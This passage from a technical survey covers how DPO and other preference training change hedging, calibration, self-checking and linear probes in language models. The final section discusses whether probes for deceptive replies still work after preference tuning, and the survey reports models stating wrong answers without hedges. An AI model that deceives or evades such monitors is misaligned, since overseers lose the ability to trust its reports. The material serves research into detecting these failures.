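Liang and colleagues then examined VLFeedback, a dataset of responses from 12 image models, rated by GPT-4V, an older judge than the three above. They looked only at pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 15%. The chosen responses contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. The difference was much smaller in the share of responses with at least one hedge, which was 60.6% for chosen responses and 55.5% for rejected ones.

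This is a correlation, and GPT-4V could have produced it by rewarding accuracy alone if the more accurate of the 12 models also hedged more.

They then trained LLaVA with DPO on about 10,000 pairs with GPT-4V's labels, at β = 0.1, and counted hedges on three benchmarks.

| | AMBER | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges before DPO | 1,413 | 441 | 20 |
| Hedges after DPO | 3,075 | 1,046 | 142 |
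| Responses with a hedge, before | 79% | 77% | 11% |
| Responses with a hedge, after | 98% | 100% | 55% |

Overall, the model hedged 2.3 times as often after DPO. The list of hedges includes "slightly" and "relatively", which don't always signal doubt, but the ratio is still 2.2 without them. The counts don't adjust for length, so longer responses may account for some of the increase, though they are unlikely to explain the sevenfold rise on MMHal-Bench.

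### How a slight bias in the labels can grow

The formula for DPO's best policy shows how a modest preference for hedging can have a large effect. Suppose the responses to a prompt differ only in whether they hedge, and the labeller picks the hedged one with probability $p$. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If a labeller picked the hedged response 55.7% of the time, training with the DPO loss would raise the share of hedged responses from 11% to 55%. If the labeller picked it 44.3% of the time, the same loss would lower the share from 11% to about 1%. At β = 0.5, the 55.7% preference would raise the share only to 16%.

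These figures show that DPO has no built-in tendency to increase or reduce hedging. They don't estimate GPT-4V's actual bias, since real training doesn't reach the optimum and real responses differ in many ways at once.

Reward models can also learn to favour hedging from their training pairs. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model was trained on pairs whose chosen responses were longer and more hedged. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging between the two responses rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

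### Labels based on the image instead of the wording

To get labels that depend less on style, Liang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. They divided the features into three groups: one that only image tokens can activate, one that only text tokens can activate, and one that both can. Some of the text-only features responded to hedges such as "seems to". The grounding score ignores these and uses only the shared features:

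$$\text{grounding} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

$S_T$ is the set of shared features that the response activates, and $S_V$ is the set that the image activates. If a response activates 50 shared features and the image activates 40 of those, the score is 0.8. Mentioning a bottle that isn't in the image should activate features that the image doesn't, which lowers the score.

The response with the higher score became the chosen response. With these labels, chosen and rejected responses of similar length contained almost equal numbers of hedges (3,032 and 2,977). DPO on the new labels also reduced hallucination much more than DPO on GPT-4V's labels. The table shows the share of AMBER responses that contained a hallucination, then the share of objects in the images that the model mentioned.

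| Hallucinated / objects mentioned (%) | Before DPO | GPT-4V labels | Grounding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.6 / 51.8 | 32.7 / 54.3 | 17.2 / 48.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30.8 / 51.8 | 33.6 / 54.8 | 17.9 / 49.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.4 / 71.2 | 63.2 / 71.2 | 57.4 / 72.5 |

The two LLaVA models hallucinated less partly because they said less. For the 7B model, the shorter response had the better grounding score in 76% of pairs, and the median difference in length was 52%. When that model generated its own candidate responses, the median difference fell to 14%. Grounding labels still led to fewer hallucinations, which appeared in 23.8% of AMBER responses compared with 28.7% for judge labels. The model mentioned about as many objects with either type of label. The advantage of grounding labels on AMBER fell from 15.5 points to 4.9, but on Object HalBench it was still 19 points.

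Liang and colleagues don't report how often the model hedged after training on grounding labels. The balanced labels suggest that hedging would have changed little, but this control is needed to show that GPT-4V's preferences caused the increase. If the model trained on grounding labels also hedged twice as often, the cause would have to be something else, such as exposure to responses from 12 other models.

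### Would another loss have done the same?

The study can't answer this. It used only DPO and mDPO, both at β = 0.1. The second is a variant of DPO that also trains the model to tie its response to the full image instead of a small crop. The study measured hedging only after DPO, in one model.

The form of the DPO loss suggests that hedges appearing equally in the chosen and rejected responses largely cancel out. ORPO, or DPO with an SFT term, also trains the model to imitate the chosen response, including any hedges it shares with the rejected one. About 46% of the responses chosen by the grounding score contained a hedge, compared with 11% of LLaVA's original answers to the short questions in MMHal-Bench and 79% of its long descriptions on AMBER. Imitation could therefore increase hedging in the short answers and reduce it in the long descriptions, even with balanced labels.

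Reinforcement learning can also reward hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains an image-captioning model with a judge that checks individual claims against the image. A model could avoid errors under this reward by writing "possibly" or "A or B". The judge's instructions therefore count a hedge as an error when the image is clear, and the training multiplies the reward $R$ by a penalty:

$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})}$$

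The caption contains $n_{\mathrm{amb}}$ vague phrases. The number allowed without penalty, $n_{\mathrm{free}}$, depends on the caption's length. With $c = 0.1$, for example, three phrases over the allowance would cut the reward by 26%.

### In text, raters and reward models tend to penalise hedges

Most of the evidence from text models suggests that preference training reduces hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced the overconfidence of early chat models to human feedback. They found that base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

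They also tested an open reward model on different ways of introducing an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedges −1.86. In the preference datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses. So the raters preferred plain wording to emphatic confidence, and were hardest on hedges.

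If the small difference between 4.47% and 5.02% came purely from a dislike of hedging, the formula above implies that DPO at β = 0.1 would cut the odds of hedging to about a third. But raters may have rejected some hedged responses because they were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the confident ones.

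In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" in five reward models, including some of the best available. All five usually scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

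Fein and colleagues found a simple correction that helped. They averaged the difference in activations between hedged and direct versions, then removed the resulting direction before the reward model computed its score. The corrected models favoured direct wording on questions they had ranked correctly without hedges, and hedged wording on questions they had ranked wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general reward model benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

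Model judges can have the same bias, even when given the correct answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form but only 47.8% after researchers added hedges. The 70B version's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges in the study went by correctness and didn't penalise the hedges.

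Several differences could explain why hedging seemed to help in the image experiment. Those judges were looking for hallucinations, so they may have favoured caution. The edits also used "appears to be", which sounds like careful description, while "I'm not entirely sure" suggests that the speaker may not know. The extra phrases may also have raised the scores on their own. A developer who wants to know whether a judge favours or penalises hedging will have to test it on the specific task.

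### Training a model to hedge when it is wrong

A fixed preference for or against hedges changes how often a model hedges, but it doesn't teach the model when to hedge. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses DPO pairs whose labels depend on both the wording and the correctness of an answer.

They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from Mistral 7B. A second copy of Mistral acted as a listener and estimated how likely it would be to accept each response. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge by how confident the rest sounded. They counted a response as accepted if its probability was above the median, 0.66, and ranked the outcomes as follows:

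| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best (tied) | Right and accepted; wrong and rejected |
| Middle | Right but rejected |
| Worst | Wrong but accepted |

This produced about 14,000 preference pairs. The preferred response is the one that sounds unsure when the answer is wrong and the one that sounds sure when it is right. In the formula above, $p$ is over one half for wrong answers and under one half for right ones, so the same loss increases hedging in the first case and reduces it in the second. To learn both, the model must have some internal signal of whether it is likely to be right.

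The results for the Mistral 7B base model, with the same listener, were:

| | Before | DPO for correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the listener's acceptance | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Accepted answers that were right | 56% | 63% | 69% |
| Right answers that were accepted | 76% | 52% | 55% |
| Questions left unanswered | 0.8% | 8.9% | 25.3% |

The model also learned to abstain, although none of the training responses were abstentions. AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 points across three base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and by 12.7 points for the chat versions.

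Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the Mistral model on five people, excluding questions they already knew the answer to. The number of wrong answers they accepted fell 47%, from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers accepted hardly changed (31 before and 30 after). Some of the improvement probably came from abstention, since people can't accept a wrong answer if the model doesn't give one. With fewer than 80 responses from each model, the size of the effect is uncertain.

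The training carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% after DPO for correctness alone. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. The trained model could also be rude when it was confident. It gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." when it was asked the date of the attack and named the right month with 100% confidence.

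Later methods have mostly dropped the listener and trained the model's stated confidence directly against whether its answer is correct. *ConfTuner* (2025) penalises the model using a version of the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true accuracy.

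*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has few chances to reward low confidence if a model almost never states it. The paper proposes adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage first, to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence. This stage trains the model to state low confidence after wrong answers without training it to reproduce those answers. It improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods tested.

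### How much a hedge tells the reader today

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues found in *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) that five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. The models answered 142 factual questions, each in a full version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence.

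They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. For a signal that is either present or absent, AUROC depends only on these two rates:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 because they used a scale with three levels. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge carried some information, but readers still couldn't rely on unhedged answers.

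Hedging was no better at revealing guesses. When the key detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. They hedged in 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

The coding didn't count "likely" or "generally" as a hedge, and the system prompt included an instruction to answer concisely, which may have discouraged qualifications. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

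Missing hedges matter because readers take plain statements as confident ones. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers marked as certain. Even a well-placed hedge can be vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%.

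Sadi and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't show how much of the missing hedging comes from preference training.

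## Overconfidence after DPO in a Llama 3.1 model

A model can be overconfident in the probabilities it assigns to its answers as well as in its wording. Users rarely see these probabilities, but developers can use them to decide when a model should look something up or pass a question to a person. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu had an expected calibration error of 19.5% on multiple-choice questions. Ai2 built this model from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using SFT and DPO.

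### Measuring calibration error

Xiao, Hou and colleagues told the model to answer with a single letter, then compared the probabilities of the four letters:

$$\hat p_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\pi(A \mid x) + \pi(B \mid x) + \pi(C \mid x) + \pi(D \mid x)}$$

The largest of the four is the model's confidence. A model that answers "B" without a hedge may have given B a probability of 95% or 40%, and the reply looks the same either way.

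Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
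|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 60% | 3 points |
| High | 50 | 95% | 80% | 7.5 points |

The ECE is 10.5%. Since no bin is underconfident, it equals the average confidence (77.5%) minus the overall accuracy (67%). The Llama model answered 62.3% of its questions correctly, so if it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 82%.

### Which stage of training caused it?

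Xiao, Hou and colleagues compared the model's pretrained, SFT and DPO stages and attributed the poor calibration to preference training. They write that pretrained models are typically well calibrated. OpenAI had seen this pattern in GPT-4. A chart reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

Pretraining minimises log loss, which is a reason to expect it to produce good calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but gets only 60% right. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, its average log loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should find such easy improvements, as long as the model can predict how likely it is to give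 each answer. DPO minimises a different loss, so the argument doesn't cover it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the pretrained, SFT and DPO versions of Mistral 7B. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

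DPO may not account for all of the Llama model's error. Xiao, Hou and colleagues' download link leads to Ai2's final Tulu 3 model, which had a reinforcement learning stage after DPO. SFT may also have contributed. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU whichever dataset they were trained on, and its experiments used Tulu 3's SFT data.

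The other three models had errors of 20.1% (Mistral 7B), 15.6% (OLMo 2 7B) and 14.2% (Vicuna 7B). Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe Vicuna as trained with RLHF, but their appendix mentions only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. If the appendix is right, Vicuna became overconfident without any preference training. The researchers chose these models partly because they were badly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. The four figures therefore don't show how common the problem is.

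### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain the overconfidence by preference collapse, a term that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It means that training pushes the policy's preference for the chosen response above the share of people who prefer it:

$$\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x) + \pi(y_r \mid x)} > p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

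Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another, and the reference model gives both the same probability. By the formula used earlier for hedging, DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of the more popular response by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, the policy produces that response 70% of the time, which matches people's preferences. At β = 0.1, the share rises to 99.98%.

This assumes the training data contains the 70/30 split, for instance because ten people labelled the pair. With only one label, DPO's optimum gives the rejected response zero probability for any β, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. IPO's target for Δ is 0.2/β for the 70/30 labels and 0.5/β for a single label.

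The table shows how often each optimal policy would produce the popular response rather than the other one, starting from equal probabilities.

| Loss and labels | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 70/30 split | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| DPO, single label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IPO, 70/30 split | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| IPO, single label | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |

IPO's finite target doesn't prevent collapse at β = 0.1 if there is only one label. DPO's exact match at β = 1 also depends on the reference model. If that model gave the popular response only 20% of the probability, its optimal share would be 37%.

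Real training stops well short of these optima. A model trained on thousands of similar pairs with conflicting single labels may also learn something closer to the 70/30 split, because it can't easily fit every label separately.

The link from preferences to exam questions is less certain. Xiao, Hou and colleagues argue that a policy trained to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses will do the same with A, B, C and D, whether or not its choice is right. This could produce the overconfidence they measured. But they worked with finished models, so they couldn't vary β or the number of labels per pair to see whether ECE changed. Xiao, Li and colleagues compared β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but they measured how closely models trained with RLHF matched a reward model's preferences, not whether the models' answers were calibrated.

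### Repairing calibration with 3,000 questions

The proposed fix, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is plain SFT on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. Xiao, Hou and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for miscalibration, but left it out because it made little difference. The penalty's small effect fits the log-loss argument, since SFT on the answers already rewards accurate confidence.

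A second version, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains on the text of the questions and keeps the penalty. It sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy. It repeats these steps as the model changes.

The main comparison was with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the four letters by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its top answer. The table shows results on 2,000 test questions from the same three datasets.

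| (%) | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy, original / CFT / RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 62.3 / 64.1 / 83.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 43.4 / 44.8 / 60.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 62.1 / 66.1 / 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 63.3 / 65.1 / 83.0 |

CFT reduced the error from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. It also kept most of what the models had learned about writing good responses. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge preferred the CFT version of the Llama model to the original 51.7% of the time. For the other three models, the rate ranged from 46.5% to 62.5%.

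CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is less secure. On a stricter measure that covers the probability of every letter, not just the top one, temperature scaling did better on all four models. The ranking can also depend on the number of bins used to calculate ECE. On science questions from a dataset not used in training, Xiao, Hou and colleagues used ten bins and found that OLMo 2's ECE was 2.3% with CFT and 11.6% with temperature scaling. With 14 bins, it was 5.7% with CFT and 2.7% with temperature scaling.

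#### The calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain RCFT's higher error by a limit, $a^*$, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error. A model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ is in the calibratable regime, where it can remove its calibration error without losing accuracy. A model above $a^*$ is in the non-calibratable regime, where some error must remain. They prove that for any accuracy $a$ there is a model whose per-letter calibration error is at most $2|a^* - a|$. For example, if $a^*$ is 60%, some model with 70% accuracy has an error of at most 20 points. They place CFT in the calibratable regime and RCFT in the non-calibratable regime.

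They leave open how to find $a^*$, and for ECE as defined above, it's hard to see why there should be such a limit. If a model is right 83% of the time and its confidence in every top answer is set to 83%, its accuracy stays the same and its ECE is zero, although its confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The results don't show a clear trade-off either. In RCFT on the Llama model, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 83.4% but left ECE at about 9%. The penalty didn't noticeably reduce ECE in OLMo 2 or Mistral. In Vicuna, it cut ECE from 12.2% to 4.7%, but accuracy fell by 23 points. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained the Llama model on the penalty alone, it reached an ECE of 0.02% by guessing, with an accuracy of 25%.

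After RCFT, the Llama model's accuracy rose 21 points on new questions from the three training datasets but only 2 points on the separate science questions. Overlap between the training and test questions could explain this difference.

### SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods more directly. They trained Qwen3 4B on the same data from seven benchmarks using SFT, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and DPO at β = 0.05. In the DPO pairs, the chosen response was the one used for SFT, and the rejected response was a random wrong label or, for maths and trivia questions, an empty string.

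For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence much as Xiao, Hou and colleagues did. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This test isn't neutral, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, according to evidence cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

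| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 16.3% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 3.4% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 13.5% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 11.7% |

AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods lowered expected calibration error (ECE), DPO more than GRPO. The starting model was already overconfident after reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how DPO affects a well-calibrated model.

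They attribute DPO's lower ECE to its higher accuracy. That explanation fits the multiple-choice tasks. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, accuracy rose by 9.7 points and ECE fell by 8.2. The explanation doesn't fit TriviaQA without supporting documents, where accuracy fell by 0.9 points but ECE still dropped from 25.5% to 17.2%. According to their figures for each bin, average confidence there fell from 72% to 53%, which almost exactly matched the accuracy.

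DPO had therefore removed the average overconfidence on TriviaQA, but confidence in individual answers was extreme. It was close to zero in the four lowest of the ten bins, where accuracy was as high as 27%, and 100% in the top five, where accuracy was as low as 62%.

The fall in AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed (0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after). The DPO model got only about 80 GSM8K problems wrong, so the 0.629 estimate is imprecise.

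#### Is DPO overconfident because it trains relative probabilities?

Xie and colleagues argue that SFT teaches a model how often each answer is correct, while DPO rewards only a relative improvement and so pushes the preferred answer towards certainty. But when confidence is the probability of "Yes" compared with "No", the relative probability is exactly what matters. If "Yes" is the chosen answer, β is 1, and the reference model favours neither answer, the DPO loss is

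$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(\text{Yes}) - \log \pi(\text{No})\big) = -\log \frac{\pi(\text{Yes})}{\pi(\text{Yes}) + \pi(\text{No})}$$

This is the log loss on the model's confidence, which should produce good calibration.

The low β is a better explanation. At β = 0.05, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 20. The optimal confidence in "Yes" is then 98% if "Yes" is correct for 55% of a group of similar questions, and 2% if it is correct for 45%. On TriviaQA, the DPO model's confidence jumped from 29% to 100% between a bin with 42% accuracy and one with 62%.

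A higher β would make the jump smaller, but it would also preserve more of the reference model's own overconfidence, so DPO at β = 1 might still have done worse than SFT. Xie and colleagues tested only one value of β, so their data can't show whether it would have.

#### When SFT helps and when it hurts

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that SFT improved calibration, with ECE falling to about 7% and 4% on two tasks, while GRPO left models extremely overconfident. In these experiments, and in CFT, the training examples were much like the test questions. SFT on general instructions seems to worsen calibration, so calibration depends on the training data as well as the loss.

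Better calibration also made confidence more useful. Xie and colleagues had models look up documents whenever their confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. With the SFT model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents.

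### Fewer errors acknowledged after DPO

Overconfidence can also affect how well a model checks its own work. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve GSM8K problems, then showed it each problem with the answer it had given and asked for a verdict of PASS or FAIL. They used DPO at β = 0.1 to train a forward version to prefer correct solutions and a backward version to prefer correct verdicts.

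The counts in the table follow from the reported percentages and sample sizes.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers marked FAIL | Right answers marked FAIL | FAIL verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 51% |
| Forward DPO | 86.6% | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 40% |
| Backward DPO | 83.6% | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) | 68% |

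Both versions acknowledged fewer of their errors. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes models more confident in their outputs. The forward version's acknowledgement rate fell by 23 points, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few errors (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 42 points).

Alternatively, forward training may have fixed the easy errors and left those that were harder to detect. Suppose the forward version corrected 12 of the original 59 errors, all previously marked FAIL, and made no new ones. An unchanged checker would still catch 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%, but the trained model caught 21. The 60% figure isn't a strict limit, because the model sampled its solutions at random and probably made some new errors.

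The backward version is better evidence against this explanation. Its accuracy hardly changed, so its errors should have been about as hard to detect as before, yet it acknowledged almost as few errors as the forward version did.

Both versions also marked fewer right answers as FAIL, so they had become less likely to give that verdict whether the answer was right or wrong. This shift may account for most of the change in the backward version, which missed more errors but was correct more often when it gave a FAIL verdict. Its training pairs could have caused the shift if PASS was usually the correct verdict in them. That is likely for a model that solves 83% of problems, but Nikazad and Ramanujan don't report the proportion of PASS and FAIL verdicts. The forward version's FAIL verdicts became less reliable, only partly because it had fewer errors to find. Its training included no verdicts,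 so its ability to check answers probably declined as a side effect.

### A preference loss designed for calibration

*TUR-DPO* (2026) weights preference pairs in the DPO loss by uncertainty, so that the model learns less from unreliable ones. The paper reports lower ECE and a lower Brier score than for SFT or standard DPO, with the largest improvement where confidence was highest. When the researchers added harmless distractions to the prompts, ECE rose by 2 points under DPO but stayed within 1 point under TUR-DPO.

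However, the confidence scores in this test came from a verifier's probabilities and a judge's confidence signals, so the results don't establish that the trained model's own answer probabilities were better calibrated. Xiao, Hou and colleagues measured the calibration of the Llama model's own answer probabilities.

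## Whether probes still work after preference tuning

Preference training changes a model's activations, so a linear probe fitted beforehand may not suit the new model. Researchers can check this in three ways, which can give different answers:

- Run the old probe, frozen, on the new model.
- Fit a new probe to the new model's activations.
- Change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's output changes.

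Suppose two of a model's activations average (0, 0) in honest replies and (2, 0) in deceptive ones. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them. If preference tuning moves the deceptive average to (0, 2), the same probe without retraining gives both kinds of reply the same average score, and its AUROC falls to about 0.5. A new probe with weights (0, 1) works as well as the old one did, but this doesn't show that the second activation affects what the model writes. Testing that requires changing the activation while the model is running.

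### Truthfulness directions transfer better than refusal directions

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They built a truthfulness probe by subtracting the average activations on false statements from the average on true ones, such as "The city of New York is in the United States".

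The probe fitted to the Llama base model worked on Meta's Instruct version without refitting. On six sets of statements, its accuracy was within 4 points of a probe fitted to the Instruct model, and on three of them it was higher. In a causal test, adding or subtracting the probe's direction flipped the Instruct model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did.

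The refusal direction from the base model did much worse. Du and colleagues removed directions from the activations on harmful requests to see whether the models would stop refusing, and added them on harmless requests to see whether the models would start. The SFT model is Ai2's Tulu 3, made from the same Llama base.

| Replies that opened with a refusal (%) | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
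| Harmful requests, no change | 99 | 98 |
| Own direction removed | 79 | 1 |
| SFT model's direction removed | – | 36 |
| Base model's direction removed | 99 | 95 |
| Harmless requests, no change | 1 | 0 |
| Own direction added | 100 | 100 |
| SFT model's direction added | – | 98 |
| Base model's direction added | 85 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. The results for the SFT model were mixed: adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction did nothing. Removing the SFT model's own direction didn't do much either.

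These comparisons don't isolate preference training, because Meta's Instruct model went through all of Meta's post-training stages and doesn't descend from the Tulu SFT model. This separate training makes it more surprising that the SFT direction worked fairly well on the Instruct model. Two organisations trained the same base model to refuse, and the resulting directions had a lot in common.

Factual knowledge was also stable. Du and colleagues swapped activations between true and false statements to find where the models stored the facts. The locations in the Llama base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when transplanted into the post-trained one, but transplants in the other direction often failed, so post-training seems to keep the old representations and add new ones.

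"Entropy neurons" affect a model's confidence by scaling the scores of all tokens up or down without changing their order, much like a temperature. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they can't explain why post-trained models are overconfident.

The truthfulness result is encouraging for monitoring, but the probe only detects whether a simple statement in the prompt is true. A deception monitor has to detect whether the model is outputting a statement it represents as false, which could depend on features that post-training changes more.

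### Probe accuracy at each stage of OLMo 2

Ai2 published OLMo 2 7B after each training stage, so researchers can study DPO separately from SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave each version 400 prompts that listed assignments, such as "Anna: invoices" and "Ben: payroll", followed by distracting text and a question about one of them. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the correct assignment.

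| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 400 | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |

Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then stayed level through DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage. Ravulapalli and Chadha say they used "the same instrument throughout", which could mean one frozen probe or a new probe fitted the same way at each stage. Refitting is more likely, since a probe fitted only to the base model would be unlikely to gain 17 points on the SFT model.

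The SFT and DPO stages used different data and training settings, and DPO came second, when the probe had less than 5 points left to gain. The results therefore don't show that SFT reshapes activations and DPO leaves them unchanged. A refitted probe could also stay at 0.953 even if the direction it reads changed substantially. Isolating DPO's effect would require training several copies of the same SFT checkpoint on the same prompts with different objectives, and repeating the runs with different seeds. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained no models and make no claim about individual objectives. The task also involves neither refusal nor deception, so the results offer little evidence about probes for either.

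They also give an example showing that an accurate probe needn't match what a model does. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1, and suppose a model's last activation equals $Z$. The model has two possible answers, with scores of 0 and $Z - 2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always gives the first answer, but a probe on the activation can recover $Z$ perfectly.

#### Frozen and refitted probes compared directly

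In a separate test, Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitted probes reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss.

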